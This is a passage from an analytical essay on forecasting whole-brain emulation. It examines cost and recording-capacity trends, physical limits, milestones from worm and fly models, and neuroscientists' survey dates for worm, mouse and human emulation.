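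The average yearly change depends only on the first and last values, because the values in between cancel out. This makes it a poor estimate of the trend if the scatter is temporary. If shocks are permanent, however, the intermediate values add no information about the drift, though they are still needed to estimate σ and therefore the forecast's uncertainty.

### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. They had yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, basing each on five yearly cost changes.

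The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies, probably because yearly changes are correlated, so a good year tends to follow a good year. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by adding one number, the same for every technology, and the formula then matched the errors at nearly all horizons. Because they chose that number to fit the errors, the match in overall size is weak evidence for the model. The match in how the errors grew over twenty horizons is better evidence, because adjusting one number did not guarantee it.

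Using up to 16 years of history made the forecasts more accurate, by about as much as expected if each technology's underlying rate stayed constant. More than 11 years ahead, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but few records were long enough to check this.

This evidence supports extrapolation in general more than extrapolation in brain science. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that had improved over their whole record, which a forecaster could not have known at the start. They dropped 13 others, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. Most of the 53 they kept are chemicals that companies made in bulk for years. The technology on the list most similar to brain mapping is DNA sequencing. Its cost fell by an average of 57 percent a year, but the year-to-year noise was about as large as the trend. In general, the faster a technology improved, the noisier its progress was.

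### Recording every neuron in a mouse

The method succeeded in Stevenson and Kording's own forecast of recording about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. According to Musacchio, they thought this feasible even with the wire arrays and microscopes of 2011. If anything, the forecast was too low, since Zanichelli and colleagues report recording several thousand neurons with the latest probes.

The forecast covered only 15 years and drew on about 50 years of data. The same trend line would take about 210 years to reach the roughly 100 billion neurons then commonly attributed to the human brain. By Farmer and Lafond's simple formula, the typical error of the 210-year forecast is 7.5 times that of the 15-year forecast on a logarithmic scale. Musacchio reports that Stevenson and Kording acknowledged how absurd the longer extrapolation sounds, but pointed out that similar extrapolations in computing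 had once sounded absurd too.

A whole mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, lies between these cases. The table uses 5,000 neurons as a round figure for the electrical record.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 neurons, electrodes | 13.8 | 7 years | 96 years |
| 5,000 neurons, electrodes | 13.8 | 3.6 years | 50 years |
| 1 million neurons, optical | 6.1 | 7 years | 43 years |
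| 1 million neurons, optical | 6.1 | 2 years | 12 years |

The 43-year wait applies the seven-year doubling time of electrodes to the starting point of optical recording. It is a useful cautious case, in which optical recording slows to the pace that electrodes kept up for decades. The 12-year wait assumes that optical recording continues at its recent pace, which is based on a much shorter record. The 96-year wait is longer than the period since electrode records began in the 1950s, so uncertainty about the slope far outweighs the other uncertainties.

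The starting value is also debatable. *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* (Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues, 2025) lists recent probes used in mammals, and the largest recording in its table has 1,401 neurons. Starting from 1,401 neurons instead of 5,000 adds 13 years to the estimate in the first row.

An accelerating fit gives much earlier dates than one with a constant doubling time. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) projects from its accelerating fit that a typical electrode recording will include a million neurons by 2045. Doubling every seven years from 1,000 neurons in 2021 would reach a million in about 2091. Both curves fit much the same data, so the 46-year difference comes almost entirely from the choice of equation.

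Small errors in the data can matter as much. Schons gives today's optical data rate as 10⁶ samples per second, but his own inputs multiply to 20 times that. The next table shows how far this error moves the date for recording a whole brain, and adds a version with Chen and Pesaran's lower sampling rate.

| Today's rate (samples per second) | Growth over 40 years | Doubling time | Wait for a mouse | Wait for a human |
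|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶, as printed | 1,000 times | 4.0 years | 55 years | 96 years |
| 2 × 10⁶, at 2 samples per cell | 2,000 times | 3.6 years | 47 years | 84 years |
| 2 × 10⁷, at 20 samples per cell | 20,000 times | 2.8 years | 26 years | 55 years |

Correcting the multiplication cuts the projected wait for a mouse by more than half. The correction raises today's value, which leaves less distance to cover and also increases the estimated growth rate. A change in the latest value has this double effect whenever a forecaster uses that value both to calculate the growth rate and as the starting point for the projection.

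### The price of a mouse connectome

The same method applies to costs, with halvings in place of doublings. The cost of mapping a neuron halved every 5.3 years on average between 1986 and 2025, reaching about $100. Schons estimates that it must fall to about $10 for a mouse connectome to cost a billion dollars. At the historical rate, the fall from $100 to $10 would take 3.3 halvings, which gives a date of 2043.

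Starting instead from the $1,000 that proofreading alone costs in rodents requires 6.6 halvings, which gives 2060. The same trend gives a date 17 years later only because the starting cost is based on a different animal's neurons.

Farmer and Lafond's model can turn the earlier date into a range. There are too few mapping projects to measure σ directly, but among the 53 technologies, σ was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For a cost falling by 0.13 a year on the log scale, this gives a σ of about 0.12. With their correction for correlated years, the model gives a 4 percent chance that the cost will reach $10 by 2035, a 50 percent chance by 2043 and a 91 percent chance by 2055. These percentages are too confident because they assume that brain mapping is a typical technology and that $100 is the right starting cost.

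One could object that costs fall because people do the work and get better at it, not because years pass. Wright's law reflects this by making cost depend on the total number of units produced so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up to Farmer and Lafond's work, found that forecasts based on Wright's law were only slightly better than those based on time alone, and that when one method was badly wrong, the other usually was too. This is expected because the two methods make the same forecast when production grows exponentially, as it roughly did for most of these technologies.

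A mouse connectome would be different because it would greatly increase production. By 2025 researchers had mapped about 145,000 neurons in complete connectomes, some 480 times as many as in the first worm. Mapping a mouse brain would multiply the total by about 480 again. If the cost per neuron continues to follow total production, it should fall another 165-fold by the end of the project, from $100 to about 60 cents, and the whole brain would cost about $160 million. Starting from $1,000 per neuron, it would cost $1.6 billion. A curve through two points is unreliable, but it shows why waiting for the price to fall could be a mistake, since the price may fall only as more neurons are mapped.

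### Adding up the work instead

Another approach is to ignore the trend and add up the cost of each step, as the Wellcome Trust did for a mouse brain in its 2023 report. According to Schons, imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, produce 500 petabytes of data and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project would take up to 17 years.

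Wellcome's *scaling connectomics* puts the proofreading at about 100,000 person-years with today's technology. Finishing it in 15 years would take nearly 7,000 people working full time. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* gives an estimated 33 person-years for proofreading the female fly's brain. Wellcome's figure is therefore 3,000 times as much work for about 500 times as many neurons.

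Even that may be too little, because it comes to about 2.6 hours per neuron, and Schons says a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. E11 Bio (2025), a nonprofit that develops mapping methods, says that tracing about 1,500 mouse neurons comprehensively took over a million manual corrections, or nearly 700 each. To finish a neuron in 2.6 hours, a proofreader would have to find and fix an error every 14 seconds. About half of a mouse's neurons are small, simple cells in the cerebellum, which lowers the average time per neuron, but not by enough to close a 15-fold gap. E11 Bio estimates that this level of effort would cost tens of billions of dollars.

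Schons is far more optimistic. He writes that three recent advances offer a path to a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million:

- **Expansion microscopy** swells the tissue to about twenty times its original size, so that ordinary light microscopes can replace electron microscopes.
- **Protein barcodes**, which E11 Bio is developing, give neurons different combinations of coloured labels, so that software can recognise separated pieces of the same cell.
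- **PATHFINDER**, Google's tracing program, saves proofreading by rejecting reconstructions that don't look like real neurons.

| Estimate | Cost of a mouse connectome | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Trend, starting from $100 per neuron | $700 million | 2043 |
| Trend, starting from $1,000 per neuron | $700 million | 2060 |
| Wellcome, 2023 | $7 billion to $21 billion, plus imaging | By about 2040, if started in 2023 |
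| Schons, 2026 | $100 million | About 2031 |

Wellcome's date is close to the first trend date, but neither is evidence for the other. The trend gives the year in which a neuron would cost $10, while Wellcome estimated how long the work would take for someone willing to pay ten to thirty times that price.

Schons's estimate implies a cost of $1.43 per neuron by 2031. With the same σ as before, that is about eight standard deviations below the forecast, even when the forecast starts from $100, so either his estimate is wrong or the old trend no longer applies.

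### How automation breaks the trend

The old cost trend could well stop applying, because it mostly reflected human labour. E11 Bio (2024) estimates that proofreading makes up more than 95 percent of the cost of a mouse connectome. If software removes most of that labour, the total will drop suddenly towards the cost of the other steps.

Suppose proofreading is 95 percent of the total cost and PATHFINDER cuts it 80-fold. The new total is 5 + 95/80, or about 6.2 percent of the old one. This 16-fold fall would have taken about 21 years on the trend, so an extrapolation made before it would have been too pessimistic. But the fall is much less than 80-fold, and proofreading is now only a fifth of the remaining cost. Further savings have to come mainly from microscopes, tissue preparation and data storage, and there is no reason for those to get cheaper as fast as proofreading did. An extrapolation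 made after the fall could therefore easily be too optimistic.

Schons's saving depends on switching to light microscopes as well as on better software. Wellcome estimates that imaging with electron microscopes would cost at least $200 million, so he could not reach his total that way even if proofreading were free.

Schons's figure looks low even for proofreading. He says PATHFINDER can handle about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. If this means an hour of a person's time, a mouse brain of 420 cubic millimetres would take about 6.3 million hours, or 3,500 person-years. At $25 an hour, the wage implied by his $1,000 for 40 hours, the work would cost about $156 million. Later in the essay, he estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones in the tens of millions, which is easier to defend.

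The New York Times (2025) reports that the American government began a $100 million effort in 2016 to scan one cubic millimetre of mouse brain. At Schons's opening figure, the same money would cover 420 times as much tissue, though the 2016 project also had to develop many of its methods.

Finished maps don't yet show the break in the trend. The male fly's map, from September 2026, took about 28 minutes of labour per neuron, compared with 26 minutes for the map of the female fly's brain in 2024. Most of the work on the male map was probably done before the new tools existed, so this is weak evidence that they don't save labour.

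A US National Institutes of Health programme should provide a better test. Schons reports that it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. The trend will have held if proofreading that thirtieth takes thousands of person-years. If it takes only a hundred or so, Schons's later estimate will look about right.

### Physical limits on recording

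Researchers map brains using dead tissue, which they can slice, swell and stain as they like. But recording neurons requires a living brain that keeps working normally, which limits how far the trend in the number of neurons recorded can continue.

In *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013), Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, including David Dalrymple of the worm forecasts, worked out what it would take to sample every neuron in a mouse brain a thousand times a second. They assumed the equipment could displace at most 1 percent of the brain's volume and warm it by at most 2 °C. The temperature limit allows about 40 milliwatts of heat, less than three times what the brain itself produces. They called their numbers first approximations and open to debate.

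A neuron's signal fades to about a third of its strength every 28 microns, so an electrode can detect spikes only within about 130 microns. Making the electrode ten times more sensitive extends this only to about 190. About 130,000 recording sites would be enough to detect every neuron, but each site would pick up about 800, and its signal can't carry enough information to tell that many apart reliably. Marblestone and colleagues put the limit at around 100 neurons per site, which would require 750,000 sites. The software of 2013 could separate only about ten, which would require 7.5 million.

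David Kleinfeld and colleagues were more hopeful in 2019. They concluded that rigid electrodes, if made from existing but unconventional materials, could record essentially every neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Their analysis considered the strength of materials, noise, the space between cells and heat from the electronics.

Kaszás and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion in 2025, because inserting a probe destroys neurons. They define a "butcher number", the number of neurons destroyed for each neuron recorded. For a typical Neuropixels recording in their table it is 4.6, with 200 neurons recorded and an estimated 927 destroyed. The lowest value is 1.5, from a flexible probe that recorded 20 neurons, and some arrays used in human patients have values near 290. They say the number has to be below 0.05 to record nearly every neuron.

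If recording one neuron destroys b others, at most a share 1/(1 + b) of the original neurons can ever be recorded, which limits how far the trend can continue. The limit is 40 percent if b is 1.5 and 18 percent if b is 4.6, and at that point all the remaining neurons would be dead. Even the 18 percent limit is only 2.5 doublings short of the whole brain, so at seven years per doubling, the number of recorded neurons could stay on trend for nearly eighty years before reaching it. The mouse would have stopped behaving normally long before then.

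Brain tissue scatters light, which limits optical recording. Visible and near-infrared light travels only 25 to 200 microns between scattering events, and a mouse's brain is several millimetres deep. Researchers usually see deeper by exciting the fluorescent indicators with intense pulses of infrared light. But Marblestone and colleagues calculated that doing this to the whole brain would overheat it in all but very short experiments, unless chemists found far more sensitive indicators. The fast doubling in optical recordings comes from the parts of the brain that microscopes can reach, and the 12-year projection assumes that it will continue in deeper tissue.

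None of these calculations rules out recording a whole mouse brain. Marblestone and colleagues discuss implanting tiny optical devices throughout the tissue, and engineering neurons to record their own activity in strands of DNA that researchers would read later. The DNA method appeared physically possible, although in 2013 nobody had made it work in neurons. If it worked, the number of neurons recorded could jump by several orders of magnitude at once, and a forecaster extrapolating from electrodes or microscopes could not predict the jump.

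## Milestones: what an intermediate success shows

A forecaster who doesn't trust a trend to continue can watch for milestones instead. A milestone is an intermediate achievement, defined in advance, that counts as evidence about a later goal. In brain emulation, the usual milestones are emulations of a worm, a fly, a mouse and then a human, in order of size. Muir (2026), in *How far are we from human brain simulation*, suggests that researchers may be only a few years from reproducing how a small animal's brain works, and that people alive today might see a human emulation. How much emulating a small animal would tell us about human emulation depends on how people define the milestone and which methods carry over.

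### What makes a milestone informative

A good milestone is specified in advance and hard to reach without the ability it stands for, and reaching it gives evidence about the next step.

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how hard a milestone is to reach by the wrong route. Let A be the ability and M the milestone. Then

odds of A after seeing M = odds of A before × P(M if A) / P(M if not A)

Suppose the milestone is a virtual worm that crawls, and someone is 20 percent confident that the model behind it captures how a worm's nervous system works. A model that does might have a 90 percent chance of crawling. If a model that captures nothing about the nervous system would have a 60 percent chance, seeing the worm crawl should raise the person's confidence to only 27 percent. If such a model would have a 1 percent chance, the same observation should raise their confidence to 96 percent.

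A milestone is informative about the next step mainly when the same methods will work there. The table shows how uneven progress has been. Its recording figures come from Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*.

| Animal | Complete wiring diagram | Share of neurons recorded at once | What a leading model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 1986 | About 50% | Crawls towards a chemical |
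| Zebrafish larva | Still in proofreading | 70 to 80% | Swims in response to what it sees |
| Fruit fly | 2024 (brain only) | About 1% | Finds the source of a smell |
| Mouse | None | 1 to 2% | Reproduces activity in part of the visual cortex |
| Human | None | Almost none | Runs 86 billion neurons with guessed wiring |

Research on the fish is ahead of research on the fly in recording neurons but behind it in mapping their wiring, so the animals don't form a single sequence of milestones. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, current microscopes can record neurons only to a depth of about 750 microns, which is enough for a worm, a larval fish or a fly but not for a mouse. Emulating a fly from recordings of its whole brain would therefore not show that the same could be done for a mouse, even if someone paid the billions of dollars that Schons cites for the mouse's wiring diagram.

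A more useful milestone would be to predict the behaviour of a small animal's neurons using only its wiring and chemistry, and then check the predictions against recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend developing methods for this in small animals because modellers of larger brains will have to rely on them.

### Forty years of the worm

John White and his colleagues took about fifteen years to produce the 1986 wiring diagram of *C. elegans*. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, was too limited for the work, so they traced neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

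The first model of the worm's crawling appeared in 1991. In the late 1990s two teams announced plans for a complete simulation. Kaufman (2011), in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*, could find no published simulation from the team at the University of Oregon, and only an initial report from the other. In about 2004 a group at Hiroshima University got further, with a virtual worm that backed away when poked on the head. The group didn't know how strong the connections were, so it had an algorithm search for strengths that produced the right response, a step Kaufman called "kind of cheating".

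OpenWorm began with a New Year's resolution that the engineer Giovanni Idili posted on Twitter on 1 January 2010. By the end of 2014, a news site had reported that scientists had uploaded a worm. Kaufman (2014), in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, replied that the scientists had built a robot based on the worm, and that its designer seemed to have set every connection to either +1 or −1. OpenWorm's software model can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass only from the neurons to the body, so the virtual worm cannot sense the results of its own movements.

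BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers introduced in 2024, closes that loop. It has 136 detailed neurons and 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards a simulated chemical much as a real worm does. The researchers checked their models of five neurons against direct electrical measurements. For the synapses, they searched for properties that would make the network's activity resemble recordings, so the connection strengths were still fitted rather than measured, twenty years after the Hiroshima model.

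### Why the wiring was not enough

In the simple model that Kaufman uses to explain the problem, a neuron fires when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... > θ

where each x is the activity of an input, each w is the strength, or weight, of its connection and θ is the neuron's threshold. A wiring diagram shows which connections exist but gives neither the weights nor the threshold. Take a neuron with a threshold of 1 and two active inputs. With weights of 2 and 1 the total is 3 and it fires, but with weights of 2 and −3 the total is −1 and it stays silent. Even if only the signs were unknown, a circuit of twenty connections could be set up in about a million ways.

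Fitting finds one set of weights that produces the desired behaviour, but many other sets may produce it too, and the rest of the behaviour may differ from set to set. Learning shows that the weights matter in living worms. A worm can learn that a certain temperature means food, and Kaufman points out that it does so without growing new neurons or connections. Two worms with the same wiring diagram can therefore behave differently.

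Synapse weights may not be enough to simulate the worm either. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *We Haven’t Uploaded Worms* doubted that one number could describe a synapse, and Kaufman agreed. Many of the worm's neurons seem to vary their voltage smoothly instead of firing pulses. The worm also makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act between cells not connected by a synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues say no simulation includes these molecules.

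The obvious remedy is to watch living neurons affect one another. For decades the only precise method was to attach an electrode to each cell, which Asterisk's essay says is feasible for about three neurons at a time. Microscopes can now film many more. One of the best datasets covers about 150 head neurons in roughly 60 freely moving worms, sampled 1.7 times a second. But only about half of the worm's neurons are in its head. The rest are spread along its body, so to record them too, a microscope would have to follow cells along the whole length of a bending animal, and following the head is already difficult.

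According to the essay, researchers can now see neurons at work throughout the worm's brain, while Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody has recorded 90 percent of the worm's neurons. These claims can both be true if "brain" means only the cluster of neurons in the head. Anyone setting a milestone called "whole-brain recording" would need to define "brain" beforehand.

More recordings would improve predictions of the worm's neural activity, but perhaps slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 study that trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict activity about 20 time steps, or 14 seconds, ahead. Doubling the data cut the error by a factor of 1.57, and from this Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting 180 steps ahead would take about 30 times as much data, or 8,400 worms. Thirty times the data is 4.9 doublings, which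 would cut the error by a factor of about nine, so they appear to assume that this would let the networks predict nine times further ahead. If the worm's nervous system is chaotic, small errors grow exponentially, and the same reduction in error would extend the predictions by much less.

### From a worm to 350 years

The forecast of 350 years from Kaufman's 2011 post can be written as a formula:

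years to a human emulation = (100 ÷ 10) × (years spent on the worm + 10)

The factor of 100 represents the extra discovery needed for a human, and dividing by 10 accounts for extra researchers. Kaufman got 350 years by counting from the wiring diagram of 1986. In the version on his blog, he counts from the first plans for a complete simulation, about ten years later, and gets 250 years.

The formula has the odd consequence that every year the worm remains unfinished adds ten years to the forecast for humans. Repeating the longer calculation in 2026, while still allowing another ten years for the worm, would give 500 years.

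Several readers objected that hardly anyone had been trying to emulate the worm. One wrote that the field was not really attempting to develop the methods it needed, because of what funders considered worthwhile science. Kaufman listed 16 people who seemed to have worked on worm emulation. He would presumably reply that the tenfold boost already allows for more people, but that treats 1986 to 2011 as a period of steady work. If the 16 researchers instead spent two years each, and finishing the worm takes ten times as much work, the worm would take 320 person-years. At Kaufman's ratio of 100, a human emulation would then take 32,000 person-years, which the 500 or so people now working on emulation could complete in 64 years.

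The comparison with the Human Genome Project is an objection to Kaufman's ratio. If most of the work is in developing methods, later successes take much less work than the first. Kaufman answered that his ratio was already about methods. He had left out progress in computers and scanning, which he expected to continue anyway, and he thought that solving the worm would amount to about 1 percent of the remaining discoveries. His reasons, such as the worm's transparency, show that some methods won't transfer, but not that 99 percent of the work would remain after the worm was solved.

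Another reader suspected that the main difficulty was the complexity of individual cells, a problem that would have to be solved for a worm as much as for a person. In that case, a worm emulation would arrive only shortly before much larger ones. If the worm were half the work and took 35 years, a human emulation would take 70 years in total, even if no more people worked on it.

Kaufman also consulted Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who works on brain scanning. Hayworth doubted that the worm was the right place to start, because researchers didn't know whether many of its synapses excited or inhibited the next cell. He thought a well-studied piece of mammalian brain, such as the retina, might be easier. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm disagreed, saying that nobody had a connectome of the retina, whereas every cell in the worm had a name and researchers could alter its genes cheaply.

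Neither Hayworth nor Kaufman mentioned the fly, which has since produced some of the best results. Software can predict from microscope images which chemical a fly neuron releases, and this usually indicates whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. Hayworth said this kind of information was missing for the worm. The fly results also count against Kaufman's formula, because they suggest that researchers can make progress on a brain hundreds of times larger before they finish work on the worm.

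A reader in the discussion pointed out that if researchers had been emulating worms for ten years without making headway on a slightly more complex animal, such as a snail, that would be evidence of a long gap between one animal and the next. Kaufman could not measure such a gap because nobody had yet emulated a worm. The worm's history is good evidence that a wiring diagram is not enough for emulation, but weak evidence about when a human emulation will arrive. Kaufman expected a worm emulation within about ten years, which was too optimistic.

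### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Lifelike behaviour is an attractive milestone because anyone can see it. The San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of it walking in a virtual world. The company says it combined a model based on the fly's connectome with a model of part of its visual system and a published virtual body, NeuroMechFly, which has 87 joints.

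Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington responded with a "digital sphinx". They connected a network based on the worm's connectome to a virtual fly, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* explains. Signals from the fly's body went to the worm's neurons, and an artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The fly learned to walk through reinforcement learning, which rewarded the system for moving like a real fly and changed only the artificial networks on either side of the worm network.

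A worm has no legs, so nothing in its wiring evolved to control six of them. If the wrong animal's brain can pass a walking test after training, then P(M if not A) is high, and passing the test is almost no evidence of a faithful brain. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia thinks any random network connected in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the company's fly was not a full copy and suggested calling it a "digital twin or an embodied model".

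The published reviews of *The digital sphinx* welcome its warning but identify gaps in the experiment. The team had not tried a shuffled worm connectome or a random network, so nobody could tell whether the worm's wiring had helped. Walking may also be a special case, because the trained network may simply have converted the worm's regular crawling rhythm into a walking rhythm. A similar conversion would be harder for a task such as visual navigation. One reviewer asked how the team could have recognised that the model was meaningless if they had not built it that way.

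Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a network of 172,433 neurons from a female fly's connectome and put it in the NeuroMechFly body without training it. Smells and approaching objects activated the network's sensory neurons, and its leg motor neurons moved the legs according to a fixed rule. They released twenty virtual flies into nine arenas containing 32 odour sources behind walls, and compared them with several controls.

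| Version | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired, with each neuron keeping its number and signs of connections | 18% |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning | 11% |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |
| The intact fly's leg commands, replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The rewired flies provide an estimate of P(M if not A), which depends heavily on how strict the milestone is. In 180 runs with each kind of wiring, the intact flies always found at least one source, and the rewired flies did so 88 times. Finding at least one source is only about twice as likely with intact wiring. But the intact flies found every source in 161 runs, and the rewired flies did so in two, a ratio of about 80. Someone who was 20 percent sure that the measured wiring mattered should move to about 34 percent after seeing a fly find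 at least one source, and to 95 percent after seeing it find them all.

This is strong evidence that the wiring matters for navigation, but the model is still far from reproducing a real fly. It passed tests of only seven of fifteen known pathways in the nervous system. Stimulating a well-known steering neuron turns the virtual fly away from the stimulated side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. A smell activates 68 percent of the model's neurons that store smell memories, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a living fly. Minnick and colleagues had to reduce the output of one class of cells to 15 percent of its original strength to bring that figure into a realistic range.

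### A checklist for emulation

Because behaviour can mislead, the milestone could instead be defined by what is inside the model. Zanichelli and colleagues list five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". The table applies them to the two most relevant models.

| Requirement | BAAIWorm | Untrained fly |
|---|---|---|
| Includes nearly all neurons | No, 136 of about 300 | Yes |
| Uses an accurate connectome | Partly, with fitted synapses | Yes, with a few known errors in the signs |
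| Represents diverse cell types | Partly | Barely, since all its neurons follow the same equation |
| Has at least point neurons, which treat a cell as a single unit that adds up its inputs | Yes, and more detailed | Yes |
| Runs at the timescale of nerve pulses | Yes | Yes |

The fly model comes close to meeting these standards, and its main weakness is cell types. The sphinx fails because its wiring belongs to another animal. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that meeting the minimum doesn't make an emulation accurate. Their list also doesn't require a model to learn, so a model could satisfy it and still fail Kaufman's test, in which simulations of differently trained worms must respond as the originals did.

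Schons prefers a stricter definition that also requires changing connections, interacting chemical signals and a virtual body. He also describes an "embodied Turing test", which a model passes if nobody can tell its movements from those in a recording of a real animal. He wrote that, as of 2025, every brain model failed this test. A sensible milestone would require the right components and then test the model on behaviours that its builders had not used to adjust it.

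Even a checklist needs fixed numbers. One version of Zanichelli and colleagues' report counts a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons, and another requires 95 percent. For a worm with 302 neurons, those minimums are 272 and 287, so a team that modeled 280 neurons could claim success by citing the first version but not the second.

### A human brain in ten years

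Henry Markram suggested in 2009 that an emulated human brain might be ready in ten years, but there were no agreed milestones along the way. He was then leading the Blue Brain Project, which had begun in 2005 with the aim of simulating a rodent's brain. In 2013, less than halfway to the 2019 deadline, related goals became part of the Human Brain Project, a larger programme with broader aims that ran until 2023.

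The Blue Brain Project published partial models of rat brains, one of them with 4.2 million neurons, about 2 percent of a rat's brain. Schons says that the project produced useful tools and data, although several of its original goals proved harder than expected. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* calls the project a failure, and Asterisk's essay says that the Human Brain Project missed goals that were ambitious and vague. These verdicts differ mainly in whether they are based on the original goals or on how useful the results turned out to be.

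Milestones set in 2009 would have made the slippage visible sooner. For example, Markram could have promised a whole rat brain by 2014 that predicted recordings its builders had not seen. A neuron count alone would have been a bad milestone. The Fudan team simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024 with wiring that was largely guesswork, yet by neuron count this met Markram's goal only five years late. Markram himself didn't accept such counts from others. When IBM said it had run a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, he called the claim a "hoax and a PR stunt", according to a reader of Kaufman's post.

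### Could emulation arrive as a jump?

All of this assumes that intermediate successes will come early enough to be useful. In the discussion under *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Katja Grace argued that they might not. She thinks technology nearly always improves smoothly, because people design each version by building on the last. An emulation would be different because it copies a design that already works. She compared the situation to an advanced civilisation keeping its nanotechnology in a locked room nearby. People might get steadily better at picking locks but gain nothing until they opened the door, when they would suddenly have all the nanotechnology.

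An emulation could go from almost never working to usually working while its parts improve only gradually. Suppose it works only if ten separate things are right, such as the wiring, the weights and the cell types. If each has a 50 percent chance of being right, the emulation works about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 percent each, it works 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent each, it works 60 percent of the time.

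Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that there is a continuum between copying a brain in detail and learning useful principles from it. As neuroscientists understood more, they could make emulations cheaper to run, reproduce particular abilities or pass ideas to AI researchers, all before an emulation was cheap enough to replace a person. He still thought emulation was more likely than most technologies to bring a big jump, especially if scanning and computing improved while understanding stayed poor. But he thought the same reasoning suggested that emulation was somewhat unlikely, since AI might advance quickly using what people learned from brains along the way.

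Grace accepted the continuum but expected a jump across much of it if a large part of the achievement came from copying. She said she couldn't think of anything else that people try to copy in this way, so there is no track record to consult.

The untrained fly gives Christiano's side some support. The calculation above treats the parts as all-or-nothing, but the fly's builders copied the wiring, left out most of the chemistry and still got part of the animal's behaviour. However, a virtual fly that finds odours has no obvious commercial value, and neither would a complete one. Useful products could therefore be absent until a human emulation worked, but progress on the fly and the mouse would give some warning.

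How much warning a working mouse would give depends on whether each animal needs mostly new methods, which Kaufman and his readers disagreed about. Kaufman believed it does, in which case a working human would probably come decades after the mouse. If the methods carry over, as they did in the Human Genome Project, his estimate of 350 years is far too long, and the human could follow soon after the mouse.

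## Expert judgement: what surveys and forecasters add

Any early estimate of how far methods for emulating a worm will carry over to a mouse has to come from the people who do the work. No chart shows this, and waiting for a mouse emulation would give the answer too late to be useful. These researchers may know which step is holding up the rest, and whether the quantity on a chart matters much for the goal. However, their careers and preferred methods may bias their estimates, and few of them have practised forecasting.

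### What a chart leaves out

Experts can offer a view about which details of the brain matter. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists about how brains store long-term memories, which an emulation would have to copy. About 70 percent agreed that memories consist mainly of connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, rather than molecular details. But a majority also thought that reading a memory out of a preserved brain would require the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. Electron microscope images show little of this chemistry. If that majority is right, the cost of mapping a neuron could keep falling without making emulation feasible.

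Experts can also try to separate causes that a trend line combines. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of a single input. Respondents thought that a slower fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. This is hard to reconcile with later measurements, which found that algorithms became about three times more efficient each year while computing became only about 1.5 times cheaper. Suspiciously many respondents answered 0 or 100 percent, so some probably misunderstood the question.

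### The neuroscientists' dates

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues recruited two groups by email between August and October 2024. The first had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, and 33 of the 273 people they could reach replied (12.1 percent). The second had presented at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 of 3,830 replied (7.3 percent). Both rates were low even though the researchers offered $75 to the first group and $20 to the second. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to take part. Of the 312 people who replied, 230 finished the survey, and the questions about dates came near the end.

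Those questions were about when someone would have emulated the whole brain of a worm, a mouse and a human. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that its behaviour would be indistinguishable. For each species, respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that this would have happened. The table shows the median answers.

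| Emulation of a | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Each row describes a typical respondent's uncertainty, not how much respondents disagreed with one another. The dates are approximate because people chose from a menu that went up in ten-year steps to 2095 and then offered only 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". Someone who rounded to 2125 could have meant any year from about 2110 to 2137.

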